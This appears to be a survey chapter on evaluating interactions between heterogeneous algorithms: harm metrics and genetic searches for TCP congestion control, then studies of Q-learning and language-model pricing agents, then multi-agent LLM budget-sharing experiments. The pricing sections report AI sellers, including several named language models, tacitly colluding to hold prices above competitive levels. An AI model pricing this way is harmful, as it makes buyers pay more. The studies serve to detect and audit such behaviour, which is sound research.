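$$\text{harm} = \frac{m_{\text{solo}} - m_{\text{compete}}}{m_{\text{solo}}}$$

Here *m* is throughput or any other quantity where more is better. For delay, where less is better, harm is the increase divided by the delay under competition. If a flatmate's download raises the delay of a video call from 40 to 50 milliseconds and cuts its throughput from 15 to 10 megabits per second, the delay harm is 0.20 and the throughput harm is 0.33.

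Some loss of throughput is unavoidable when a flow arrives on a full link. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, therefore subtract the loss that equal sharing would have caused:

$$\text{relative harm} = \text{harm} - \left(1 - \frac{N_\beta}{N_\alpha + N_\beta}\right)$$

where $N_\beta$ is the number of existing flows and $N_\alpha$ the number of newcomers. Suppose a CUBIC flow gets 100 megabits per second alone and 30 beside one newcomer. Harm is 0.70, the expected loss is 0.50, and relative harm is 0.20.

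Relative harm can show which flow is the victim when Jain's index cannot. Ware and colleagues ran one CUBIC flow beside three flows of BBR version 1 on two different links, and Jain's index was 0.8 on both. On the 100 Mbit/s link with a 320 ms round trip, relative harm was −0.2. CUBIC lost about 55 per cent of its solo throughput, less than the 75 per cent it would have lost under equal sharing. On the 50 Mbit/s link with a 20 ms round trip, CUBIC lost about 95 per cent, and relative harm was +0.2.

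These numbers also show a weakness in relative harm. At a value of 0.20, CUBIC keeps 30 per cent of its solo throughput beside one newcomer but only 5 per cent beside three. Because a flow can lose at most all of its throughput, the value cannot exceed $N_\beta/(N_\alpha+N_\beta)$. Five newcomers that completely starve one CUBIC flow score 0.17, while one newcomer that completely starves five CUBIC flows scores 0.83. A search for the highest relative harm will therefore favour links with many existing flows and few newcomers, and it may rank the starvation of a lone CUBIC flow low.

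### How much harm to allow

The 2019 paper suggests accepting a newcomer if it harms CUBIC flows no more than CUBIC flows harm one another. Existing traffic already meets that standard, so it is attainable, and the newcomer does not have to imitate CUBIC's rule. The authors openly accept a bias towards existing traffic, because their definition of harm ignores how the newcomer fares. Sage and Astraea would pass easily when the buffer is large, because they gave up nearly the whole link to CUBIC in that setting. An engineer who wants to know whether the newcomer itself suffers has to measure separately how much CUBIC harms it.

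The standard becomes harder to apply once flows differ in size. Suppose that under the existing algorithm, large transfers get 75 per cent of a link and short ones 25. Ware and colleagues consider three limits for a short flow that runs the new algorithm:

- It may do as much harm as an existing short flow does, which is 0.25. The newcomer could then never improve on the poor deal that short flows get.
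- It may do as much harm as the worst existing workload does. If one rare workload starves other flows, every newcomer could do so too.
- It may do as much harm as an existing short flow either causes or suffers, whichever is greater. Here the limit is 0.75.

They prefer the last but do not consider it final. They also reject BBR's treatment of CUBIC as a precedent for new algorithms, since one bad pairing could then excuse any other. They leave open whether average or worst results should count, and how widely used an algorithm must be before it deserves protection. All three limits apply to every network and workload, so no finite set of tests can prove that an algorithm meets them.

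Harm also takes more work to measure than Jain's index, because it needs a baseline run. Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022), in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*, tested whether the extra work is worthwhile. They ran pairs of flows for five minutes at a time on a physical test network, with 40 combinations of link speed, delay and buffer size. Their baseline was the existing algorithm running beside a copy of itself. For CUBIC beside Reno, throughput harm and fairness varied across the links in almost the same way, so measuring harm added little, though it did show that CUBIC's effect on Reno was worse in delay than in throughput. For BBR version 2 beside CUBIC, throughput harm and fairness diverged, because CUBIC flows do not share perfectly even among themselves and a fairness measure counts that imbalance against the newcomer too.

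Islam and colleagues also compared BBR with CUBIC, which is more aggressive than Reno but spread without breaking the Internet. On links with a large bandwidth-delay product, BBR took at least 1.6 times as much from CUBIC as CUBIC took from Reno in half the cases, and at least twice as much in 38 per cent. By that comparison, BBR version 2 would have disrupted existing traffic more than CUBIC did. They conclude that harm is the better guide to deployment.

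### When to measure

The length of a test can change its result. Ware and colleagues ran one CUBIC flow beside two flows of BBR version 3 for three minutes, at 200 megabits per second with a round trip of 160 milliseconds. CUBIC averaged 22.7 megabits per second over the whole run but only 4.2 once the flows had settled, while an equal share would have been 67. On another link, including the early period exaggerated the imbalance instead, suggesting that CUBIC was crowding out BBR when the two ended up nearly equal.

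Mixed traffic may oscillate steadily and never settle at fixed rates, so the program looks for the point after which the size of the swings in throughput stops changing. If it finds no such point, it discards the first minute and flags the experiment. Discarding the first minute every time would have been a fair substitute in most cases, but it changed the average throughput by at least a tenth for 17 per cent of about 32,000 flows.

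Many Internet flows end long before sending rates settle. The 2026 paper tests the effect of such flows by starting several ten-second flows beside one long CUBIC flow and comparing the result with that of equally short CUBIC flows. In one case, short BBR version 1 flows reduced the data the long flow downloaded by 53 per cent and short CUBIC flows reduced it by 26 per cent, so relative harm was the difference, 0.27. Relative harm can also be based on how long the long flow takes to regain its earlier speed. After four short BBR version 3 flows on a fast link, relative harm on this measure was 0.75, which by the paper's formula means that recovery took about 15 seconds longer than after four short CUBIC flows.

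### A genetic search for harm

An engineer with a measure and a stopping rule still has to choose the links. Published evaluations usually cover a few common settings, which the algorithm's designers often pick. Ware and colleagues built HarmGen to look for the worst settings automatically.

HarmGen is a *genetic algorithm*, a search that breeds new candidates from the best ones found so far. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: link speed (25 to 400 megabits per second), round-trip time (10 to 320 milliseconds), buffer size (0.25 to 5 bandwidth-delay products), and the number of flows of each kind (one to five). The search works as follows:

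1. It draws 60 candidates at random and measures the relative harm of each on an emulated link, with one run for the existing flows alone and one with the newcomers present.
2. It keeps the 30 most harmful candidates and pairs them at random.
3. Each pair produces two new candidates. For each of the five numbers, a coin toss decides whether to blend the parents' values. If the parents have link speeds of 100 and 300, for example, the children might get 150 and 250.
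4. About 30 per cent of the children undergo mutation, in which each number has a 40 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. This keeps the search from settling too early on one corner of the range.
5. The 30 parents and their 30 children form the next population, and the cycle repeats until the budget of 300 experiments runs out.

The authors tested the search on Reno and Westwood, two older algorithms, because harm between them is hard to find. Most random settings caused little harm, but a few caused a lot. The table compares the 100 most harmful settings that HarmGen found with the top 100 from three other methods. Hill climbing changes one number at a time, keeps the change if harm rises, and restarts elsewhere when it gets stuck.

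| Other method | Experiments | HarmGen's top 100 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 300 | Higher in 98% of comparisons, by a median of 45.4% |
| Hill climbing | 300 | Higher in 99% of comparisons, by a median of 8.1% |
| Sweep over a grid | 3,500 | Lower by a median of 27.9% |

The small lead over hill climbing is misleading, because hill climbing was erratic. Over ten repetitions, its median gap to HarmGen ranged from 5 to 51 per cent. The large gap to the sweep is also misleading, because the top 100 make up a third of HarmGen's experiments but only 3 per cent of the sweep's. HarmGen came close to the sweep's worst value after about 200 experiments. With 500 experiments, it found settings worse than any in the sweep, so the sweep's 3,500 evenly spread experiments had missed the worst case.

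Its most harmful settings were also about as varied as those from random search. Variety is useful to a developer, who can learn more from several different failures than from twenty slight variations of one.

### From BBR version 1 to version 3

The paper compares two versions of BBR using a different tool, Mahak, which another group had built. Mahak runs experiments on a small part of the range and fits a statistical model to predict the rest, choosing each new experiment where the model is least certain. After Mahak had covered 4 per cent of the range, its predictions of relative harm for long flows were off by 0.046 on average.

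Mahak predicted that BBR version 1 would harm CUBIC most at around 25 megabits per second with a round trip of about 10 milliseconds. In the same region, the predicted harm from version 3 was 81 per cent lower. An experiment at 25 megabits per second with a longer round trip and a very small buffer showed a similar improvement. The harm that one BBR flow caused to five CUBIC flows fell from 0.68 with version 1 to 0.09 with version 3. The authors think the main reason is that later versions react to packet loss.

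The improvement did not extend to links with both high speed and long delay, where harm stayed roughly the same, or to some of the worst cases with short flows. For example, on a 175 megabit-per-second link, a long CUBIC flow took about as long to recover from four short version 3 flows as from four short version 1 flows. Testing only on slow links would have made the problem look almost solved.

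Changing conditions can even reverse the ranking. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) also uses a genetic search, but it varies a link's speed and delay every few seconds, whereas HarmGen holds them fixed. It found a sequence of conditions after which CUBIC got 12 times the throughput of BBR version 1. When version 3 replaced version 1, BBR got 11.6 times the throughput of CUBIC. These figures come from the last ten seconds of an extra minute on a steady link, so the imbalance outlasted the changes that triggered it. Ahmed and colleagues attribute it to faults in the BBR software that their other tests had exposed. In one of those tests, a flow ran normally for 40 to 80 seconds and then sent only one packet at a time for the rest of the run.

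*TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) reports that how BBR and CUBIC shared a wireless link depended on the BBR version. Version 1 dominated CUBIC, version 2 often yielded to it, and version 3 alternated with it, one surging while the other collapsed. A safety result for BBR beside CUBIC therefore needs to specify the BBR version.

### When a search finds nothing

A single harmful setting refutes the claim that an algorithm is safe to run alongside CUBIC. A search that finds none does not prove the claim, and the strength of its evidence depends on the method used to choose the settings.

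Random search is poor at finding harm, but its failures are easy to interpret. If 300 randomly chosen settings all turn out to be harmless, harmful settings probably make up less than 1 per cent of the range, because a sample of 300 would miss a larger share less than one time in twenty. A genetic search concentrates on promising areas, so the same calculation can't be applied when it finds no harm, although that result may well be stronger evidence in practice. The best reason to trust the result is the method's record of finding harm that other methods have already confirmed, and HarmGen's record rests mainly on one pair of algorithms.

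Neither figure describes the Internet, because one per cent of a search range could include a very common kind of home connection or no real connection at all. The search may also miss harm just outside its range. Orca and Astraea did the most damage to CUBIC with a buffer of 0.2 bandwidth-delay products, but HarmGen's range starts at 0.25.

A search tool can also wrongly suggest that an algorithm is safe. When Ware and colleagues used Mahak on short flows, it kept running experiments in one small area and predicted almost no harm in the areas it had not tested, so its map alone would have made the algorithm look safe.

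Random variation between runs can also make a search overstate the harm. Ahmed and colleagues found that the most harmful setting in a search usually looked less harmful when they tested it again, because some of the highest measurements were high by chance. They now reserve a tenth of the search time for retesting the 25 candidates that looked most harmful.

They also showed that finding an algorithm's weakness can depend on the comparison. They searched for conditions under which one of 17 algorithms from the Linux kernel did much worse than another when each had the link to itself. The searches covered every ordered pair under two weightings of speed against delay, and 448 of the 544 succeeded. Every algorithm had a weakness that at least one comparison exposed, so someone who saw only one of the 96 failed searches could have mistaken a vulnerable algorithm for a robust one.

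Those 544 searches would take 45 days if run one after another at two hours each, and none of them involved competition between flows. An eighteenth algorithm would add 68 searches, because it would have to take both roles against each of the 17 others under both weightings. The number of searches for harm between pairs grows in the same way, because harm to CUBIC and harm from CUBIC need separate searches.

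Links that carry three or more algorithms at once are a bigger problem. HarmGen's range includes 25 mixes of two algorithms, with one to five flows of each. A third algorithm raises this to 125 mixes and a fourth to 625. If a sweep grew in proportion, 3,500 experiments with two algorithms would become 87,500 with four. At three minutes per experiment, testing would take half a year instead of a week, although engineers can run many experiments in parallel. The order in which flows start decided some of Orca's results, and varying it would multiply the number of experiments again. Formal verifiers can cover whole ranges without running each case, but they have made little progress with competing flows.

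Learned senders have had less of this scrutiny than older ones. The searches by Ware and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues covered only hand-written algorithms. Chen and colleagues tested learned senders against an adversary, but only one flow at a time. They then retrained Orca on the difficult conditions the adversary had produced, which raised its link utilisation under attack from 85 to 92 per cent. Retraining produces a different sender, so the developer has to repeat any earlier search for harm to its neighbours. If each search is as long as HarmGen's, this takes at least 15 hours of test traffic for each peer algorithm after every round of training.

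## Simulated markets where different pricing algorithms meet

Network researchers usually test a new sender beside an older one, but most pricing simulations give every seller the same algorithm. In the best-known simulation, by Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers settled on prices well above the competitive level without being instructed to cooperate. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut the other for one round, the other cut its price too, and then both raised their prices back to the earlier level.

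That response looks like the reward and punishment that define collusion. If punishment holds the price up, a seller that has learned to punish might keep prices high against many kinds of rivals. If two identical programs just settled on a high price while training together, that price may disappear when one of them is replaced.

### How a Q-learner revises its estimates

In a Q-learning seller's table, each row stands for a pair of prices that the two sellers may have charged in the last round, and each column for a price that the seller could charge next. The entry $Q(s,p)$ estimates the total future profit from charging *p* after the pair *s*, with each later round counting 5 per cent less than the one before. After every round, the seller revises one entry:

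$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here *π* is the profit just earned, *s′* is the pair of prices just charged, *δ* is the discount factor of 0.95, and *α* is the learning rate, often 0.15. At that rate, the new entry is 85 per cent old estimate and 15 per cent new evidence.

In the two-seller market described earlier, suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925. Staying there forever is worth 0.337/0.05, or 6.74. If a seller's entry for undercutting to 1.66 is 7.00, it tries the cut. It earns 0.412, but the rival cuts its price in response, and the best entry in the new row is only 6.20. The new evidence is 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.20, or 6.30, which lowers the entry to 6.90. After three such attempts the entry is below 6.74, and the seller prefers the high price. If the rival had ignored the cut, the new evidence would have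 been about 6.82, and undercutting would have remained the better choice.

The seller sometimes charges a random price to gather this evidence. It does this less often as training goes on, and eventually it always charges the price with the highest entry.

### Punishment or poor learning

Several economists doubt that punishment explains the high prices. Abada and Lambin blamed incomplete experimentation, since a seller that stops trying low prices too early may never learn that undercutting is profitable. Bichler and colleagues report that in later work by Abada and others, Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes pointed out that a Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged. When they let sellers also estimate what the other prices would have earned, prices usually fell to the competitive level.

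Banchio and Mantegazza described a fault they call spontaneous coupling, in which two sellers' errors become correlated. If both happen to cut their prices in the same rounds, each records a poor profit for the low price, even though cutting alone would have been profitable, and both raise their prices again. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), they also report proving that collusion does not arise if the sellers update their estimates for all prices together.

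Another objection is that Q-learning is too slow to matter. The table in Calvano and colleagues' market has 3,375 entries, and the sellers need about a million rounds to settle, or 114 years if each round lasts an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced the table with neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. These sellers reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds, or six years of hourly pricing, and on average gained about 30 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly.

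Frick then froze the sellers and made one of them undercut for a round. In 36 per cent of these tests, undercutting did not pay, and the rival typically cut its price for one round and then gradually raised it. But the share was higher, 41 per cent, after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to gain from undercutting. The share alone is therefore a poor measure of learned punishment. In the remaining tests, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent, averaged over 100 rounds. A gain of 0.02 per cent on that average equals 2 per cent of one round's profit.

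Poor learning can produce high prices without any punishment, as Chica, Guo and Lerman prove in *Learning to Charge More* (2026). Suppose all entries in both sellers' tables start at zero, and both sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. The entry for that price becomes positive while the alternatives stay at zero, so both sellers repeat it forever and never learn that undercutting is more profitable. The same can happen at the competitive price, so chance can decide which price the pair ends up charging. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of such a lock-in, but the bound may be tiny when experimentation lasts long. The paper also describes tables that do produce punishment, so its theory allows both explanations for high prices.

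In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the original explanation more directly. They rebuilt Calvano and colleagues' market and saw the same price cut and recovery. But when they switched learning off, they found that the punishment deterred only a kind of undercutting that no profit-maximising seller would choose. They conclude that high prices survive because the sellers never try the undercutting that would be profitable.

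The evidence now favours poor learning as the explanation for simple Q-learners' high prices, though some of Frick's more advanced sellers do seem to punish undercutting. Buyers pay the same in both cases, and a regret-based audit could flag both. But the explanation matters for predicting what happens when a seller meets a new rival, which may well try undercutting even if the old one never did.

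### Sellers that trained apart

A company would probably train its pricing algorithm in a simulation, without access to its competitors' programs, rather than let an untrained one charge customers random prices for years. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) imitates this by training sellers in separate markets and then matching them. Collusion disappeared once they were matched, and further learning did not bring it back.

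The paper attributes this to overfitting, in that each seller had adapted to the particular rival it trained with. Suppose one pair has learned to return to high prices after both sellers charge 1.55, and another pair after both charge 1.60. Each convention works within its own pair, but if a seller from the first pair meets one from the second, each may wait for a price that the other never charges.

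But sellers can collude without training together. When the researchers restricted the strategies that the algorithms could learn, the algorithms became able to collude with partners they had not trained with. Companies that agreed on such restrictions, or bought software that had them, could each train alone and still end up with high prices.

### When designers choose the settings

Competing companies might not choose the settings that produce collusion in simulations. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice as a game between two designers. Each designer gives a Q-learner a learning rate, a rate of random experimentation and a discount factor, each chosen from ten values. The seller with the lower price gets all the buyers. The paper reports 40 simulations of each of the one million pairings, which would have taken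 about 4,630 days without parallel computing.

Only one pairing was an equilibrium, meaning that neither designer could gain by changing only their own settings. Both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and random prices in 27.8 per cent of rounds, so at least one of the two sellers charged a random price in 48 per cent of rounds. Prices fluctuated, and average profits were only slightly above the competitive level. In the pairings with the best joint results, a cautious, slow learner earned more than a fast learner that experimented often. None of these pairings was an equilibrium, so Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires designers to coordinate their settings.

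This conclusion depends on the options the designers had. Both had to use Q-learning. They could choose only a fixed rate of experimentation, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sellers gradually stopped experimenting. The payoffs also counted profits from the first round, which penalises experiments that a company could run in a simulation. Selfish choice of an algorithm does not guarantee low prices. In the equilibrium that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated, the owners could pick any program, and buyers paid an average of 0.74 for a product that cost nothing to make.

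### People against a trained algorithm

A pricing algorithm's rival may also be a person. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play a pricing game in pairs, five times with changing partners. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and the seller with the lower price sold to all 60 simulated buyers, who would pay at most 4. After each round, the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing.

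In one group, participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game. The algorithm had trained against other algorithms and no longer learned. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charges 1. Two copies always charge 4 and earn 120 each per round.

The algorithm also seems well protected against other opponents. A rival that undercuts it with a price of 3 earns 180, but in the next round the algorithm charges 1. If the rival also charges 1 to restore the high price, it earns 30. A rival that repeats this cycle averages 105 per round, less than the 120 it would earn by cooperating. A rival that maximizes only its own profit therefore would not gain by undercutting.

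Of 127 markets with one person and one algorithm, 44 fell into this cycle, and the person cooperated consistently in only about a quarter. The cycle lowers the person's profit by 15 per round in theory, but it cuts the algorithm's profit from 120 to 15. Normann and colleagues think these participants wanted to beat their opponents. They consider a misunderstanding unlikely, because everyone had practised against the algorithm and read about its past results.

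In the first game, access to the algorithm raised the average market price from 2.52 to 3.16. By the fifth game the effect had reversed, with a price of 3.12 among people who never had access to the algorithm and 2.72 in the group that could delegate to it. In another group, participants received the algorithm's recommendations but could override them, and the price was 2.22. They often refused to charge 1 when the algorithm recommended it. This prolonged the punishment, because the algorithm recommends 4 again only after both sellers have charged 1.

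A test with two copies of the algorithm would have predicted a price of 4. The algorithm's protection against undercutting worked only against rivals that maximise their own profit, and not all the people in the experiment did so.

### Language models as sellers

It is unclear how many companies use Q-learning to set prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that it is particularly widespread, though Normann and colleagues cite a survey in which 27 per cent of repricing companies called their algorithms self-learning. A language model needs no training in the market, because a company can describe the task in a prompt.

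Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market. As Lee describes the experiment, each model received recent market data, its own notes from earlier rounds, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The experiment ran for 300 rounds. The sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and their notes often mentioned the danger of a price war. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went.

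*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same market to test what happens when sellers differ. Most of the sellers ran a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each seller received data from up to 100 past rounds and its own previous plan, but not the demand formula. The prompt set its discount factor to 0.95 ("patient") or 0 (short-sighted). A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs per pairing. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93.

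| Pair of sellers | Rounds until prices stayed close | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 195 | 1.80 |
| Patient models of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 458 | 1.78 |
| Patient and short-sighted model | 141 | 1.62 |
| Two patient models, one unable to see its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 |
| Two short-sighted models | 159 | 1.47 |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that kept learning | Never | 1.58 |
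| Patient model and a frozen Q-learner | Never | 1.51 |

Most differences between the pricing algorithms lowered prices, but a difference in model size had almost no effect. In the run described in detail, the larger model held a steady high price, and the smaller model varied its price before learning to follow it.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the result with the Q-learners to the two algorithms' incompatible ways of responding to each other. The Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner and jumped between prices according to its table. The language model held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to foster cooperation. The Q-learner did not respond to this, and the language model eventually cut its price. The two did not keep their prices close together for 100 rounds in any of the 20 runs.

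The paper's claim that this pairing disrupts collusion entirely is too strong. Its convergence test measures whether prices stay close, not whether they are high, and two short-sighted models pass it at the competitive price. In the pairing with the Q-learner that kept learning, the price was still 8 per cent above the competitive level, about as high as in the pair with unequal data. The figures for the Q-learner pairs may also be a little low, because they use the cheaper seller's price in the final round. With the paper's settings, a Q-learner would charge only about 250 random prices during training, too few to fill a table with thousands of entries. A better-trained one might behave differently.

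Keppo and colleagues report that patient sellers raised prices by 22 per cent in a market of two, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. The figures for three or more sellers need correcting because every rise was measured from the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table uses benchmarks recalculated from the study's demand formula.

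| Sellers | Rounds until prices stayed close | Price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | Never | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Four raised prices about as much as two did, and even five kept prices well above the competitive level, although they never converged on a common price. Prices moved closer to the competitive level as the number of sellers rose from three to five, but in each of these markets they stayed further above it than the original figures suggest.

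Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. When one of them was short-sighted, the average fell to 2.00. They see this as the same weakening of collusion, which fits the lower price but not the profits. If both sellers had charged 2.31, each would have earned 0.239 per round, little more than the competitive 0.223. At 2.00, each would have earned 0.333, close to the monopoly profit of 0.337. Mixing the two kinds of seller therefore helped buyers somewhat and brought the sellers close to their maximum joint profit. When two patient sellers were also instructed to avoid collusion, their price fell to 1.04, almost the cost of the product.

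### Four vendors in one market

Lee mixed models from different companies in a four-seller market with the same demand formula. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All were from their providers' cheapest tiers and ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each seller was given the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. The sellers could not message each other, and the prompt did not mention undercutting or cooperation.

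Undercutting is tempting in this market. At the monopoly price of 2.054, each seller earns 0.201 per round. Suppose one of them cuts its price to 1.50. In the demand formula, its product now has the weight $e^{(2-1.5)/0.25}$ = 7.39, each rival's has 0.81, and buying nothing has 1. The seller's share of potential buyers is

$$\frac{7.39}{7.39 + 3 \times 0.81 + 1} = 0.68$$

and its profit is (1.50 − 1) × 0.68, or 0.34. Each rival's profit falls to 0.08. The best possible cut, to about 1.61, would raise the seller's profit by 77 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in the two-seller market.

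The fear of losing future profit can still outweigh this temptation. If rivals respond to a cut by charging the competitive price forever, undercutting does not pay as long as the discount factor is at least

$$\frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{\pi^D - \pi^N}$$

where $\pi^D$ is the profit from the best cut, $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit and $\pi^N$ the competitive profit. This threshold is 0.40 with two sellers and 0.56 with four. Four sellers therefore need more patience, but a discount factor of 0.95 is more than enough in both markets. Whether prices stay high depends on how the sellers actually respond to a cut.

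Lee ran each of 11 market compositions 20 times, for 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. A run counted as settled if a price changed in at most five of those rounds. The collusion index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. For each mixed market, the third column gives the average index of the markets in which all four sellers ran the same model from that mix.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average of the identical markets | Price | Settled runs (of 20) |
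|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
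| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixing different algorithms did not by itself clearly lower collusion. The average collusion index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with identical algorithms, a difference that could easily be chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly found that pairs of models from different vendors colluded about as much as identical pairs.

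The mix of models mattered much more. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude mostly stopped responding to undercutting. When a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own price in the next round only about one time in five. Prices therefore tended to stay at the level they had reached after 30 rounds, which was usually high when Gemini was in the market.

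GPT sellers, by contrast, kept moving their prices a little towards their rivals', and the rivals responded, so prices rarely settled. When two of the four sellers were GPT, at most 3 of 20 runs settled, even if the other two were Claude or Gemini. All-Claude and all-Gemini markets each settled in 19 of 20 runs. Markets without GPT settled about as often with a mix of models as with a single model.

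Gemini raised prices but gained the least from it among the three models that colluded. In markets with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average while DeepSeek charged 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each DeepSeek seller about 27 per cent more sales and 18 per cent more profit than a Gemini seller. Gemini rarely cut its price in response, so the gap persisted. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs and Gemini in one. Older theories of price leadership describe the same pattern, in which followers charge slightly less than the leader and take its customers. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the seller that raised the price would find one that profited little from doing so.

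The evidence for individual mixtures is not strong. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, none has a significant effect in the study's main test, and only the market with one of each model has one in an alternative test. The result for Gemini with GPT is especially unreliable. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days, and mixing appeared to lower the index by 0.30 in one batch and raise it by 0.43 in the other. The study also used only one prompt, and larger models or more reasoning might change the results.

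### Why the two studies can disagree

Keppo and colleagues recommend using a variety of algorithms to protect against collusion, while Lee finds that variety alone does little. Their results conflict less than their conclusions. In their most similar markets, which had four DeepSeek sellers, average prices were 1.63 and 1.51, although the models and prompts differed.

The studies mixed different kinds of sellers. A Q-learner that jumps between prices behaves more like Lee's GPT sellers than like Claude or Gemini, and in both studies such a seller kept prices from settling. The large and small DeepSeek models behaved like Lee's Gemini and DeepSeek sellers. One model held a high price, the other adapted to it, and prices stayed high in both studies. The outcome depended on how the other seller responded to prices, which is hard to predict from the number of different programs in the market.

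They also define stability differently. In Keppo and colleagues' simulation, four sellers' prices kept moving between about 1.55 and 1.65, which the study's test counts as stable because the prices were close together. Lee's test would probably have counted the same market as unsettled. Two sellers that held their prices at 1.80 and 1.95 would pass Lee's test but fail Keppo and colleagues' test.

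### What a test on identical sellers would have predicted

Lee also reports the index separately for each model's sellers. Each row below follows one model through different markets.

| Model | Beside copies | Beside two Gemini | Beside two Claude | Beside two GPT | Beside two DeepSeek | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.95 | – | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
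| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.26 | – | 0.12 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.32 | – | −0.48 | −0.29 |

When Claude sets prices alongside copies of itself or Gemini, collusion is strong and prices are very stable. Its collusion index falls by two thirds alongside DeepSeek, and prices rarely settle alongside GPT. A certifier who tested Claude only with copies of itself would not have expected either change.

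The opposite mistake, approving a harmful agent, would be worse for buyers. A certifier might approve DeepSeek after testing it against copies of itself, because half of those runs ended near the competitive price. But with the same prompt and two Gemini sellers as competitors, it captured 87 per cent of the available extra profit. It only had to stop undercutting once the market had settled, without raising the price itself.

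A certifier could misjudge GPT even without a change of rivals. When GPT competed against copies of itself, the sellers charged 2.62 on average, far above the monopoly price, and earned little because many buyers left. A certifier could mistake GPT's negative index in that market for a sign of fierce competition. GPT's index was even lower in the market with one of each model, where its average price was 1.36, close to the competitive level.

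## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In the simulated markets, a language model could affect its rivals only through the price it charged. Companies also use language models as agents that send messages, run programs and spend money. Such an agent can break a promise to a peer or cancel a peer's work, but neither can happen when the model is tested alone.

Most experiments with groups of agents study a team in which one developer picks the members, gives each a role and sets a common goal. Fewer study independent agents that serve different users or compete for the same customers, although that is the situation on a network link or in a market.

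### Separate users, one budget

Some earlier work on shared resources used games such as GovSim, which tests whether language models use a common resource sustainably. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, object that such games score a payoff rather than a result a user would notice. They built 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete for one resource and the users have no common goal. Either each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to message the others, or a single coordinator agent served everyone. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

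The scenarios closest to a network link involve a budget for computation. Between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a list of jobs overnight, and all the jobs draw on one allowance of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the allowance is 100 million. Each agent learns how important a job is only from the deadlines and consequences its own user mentions. For some jobs, finishing five of the ten parts earns 82 per cent of the value, so the best plan may be to stop a job early and give the tokens saved to another researcher's job.

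The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of what the best plan would have achieved.

| | Coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

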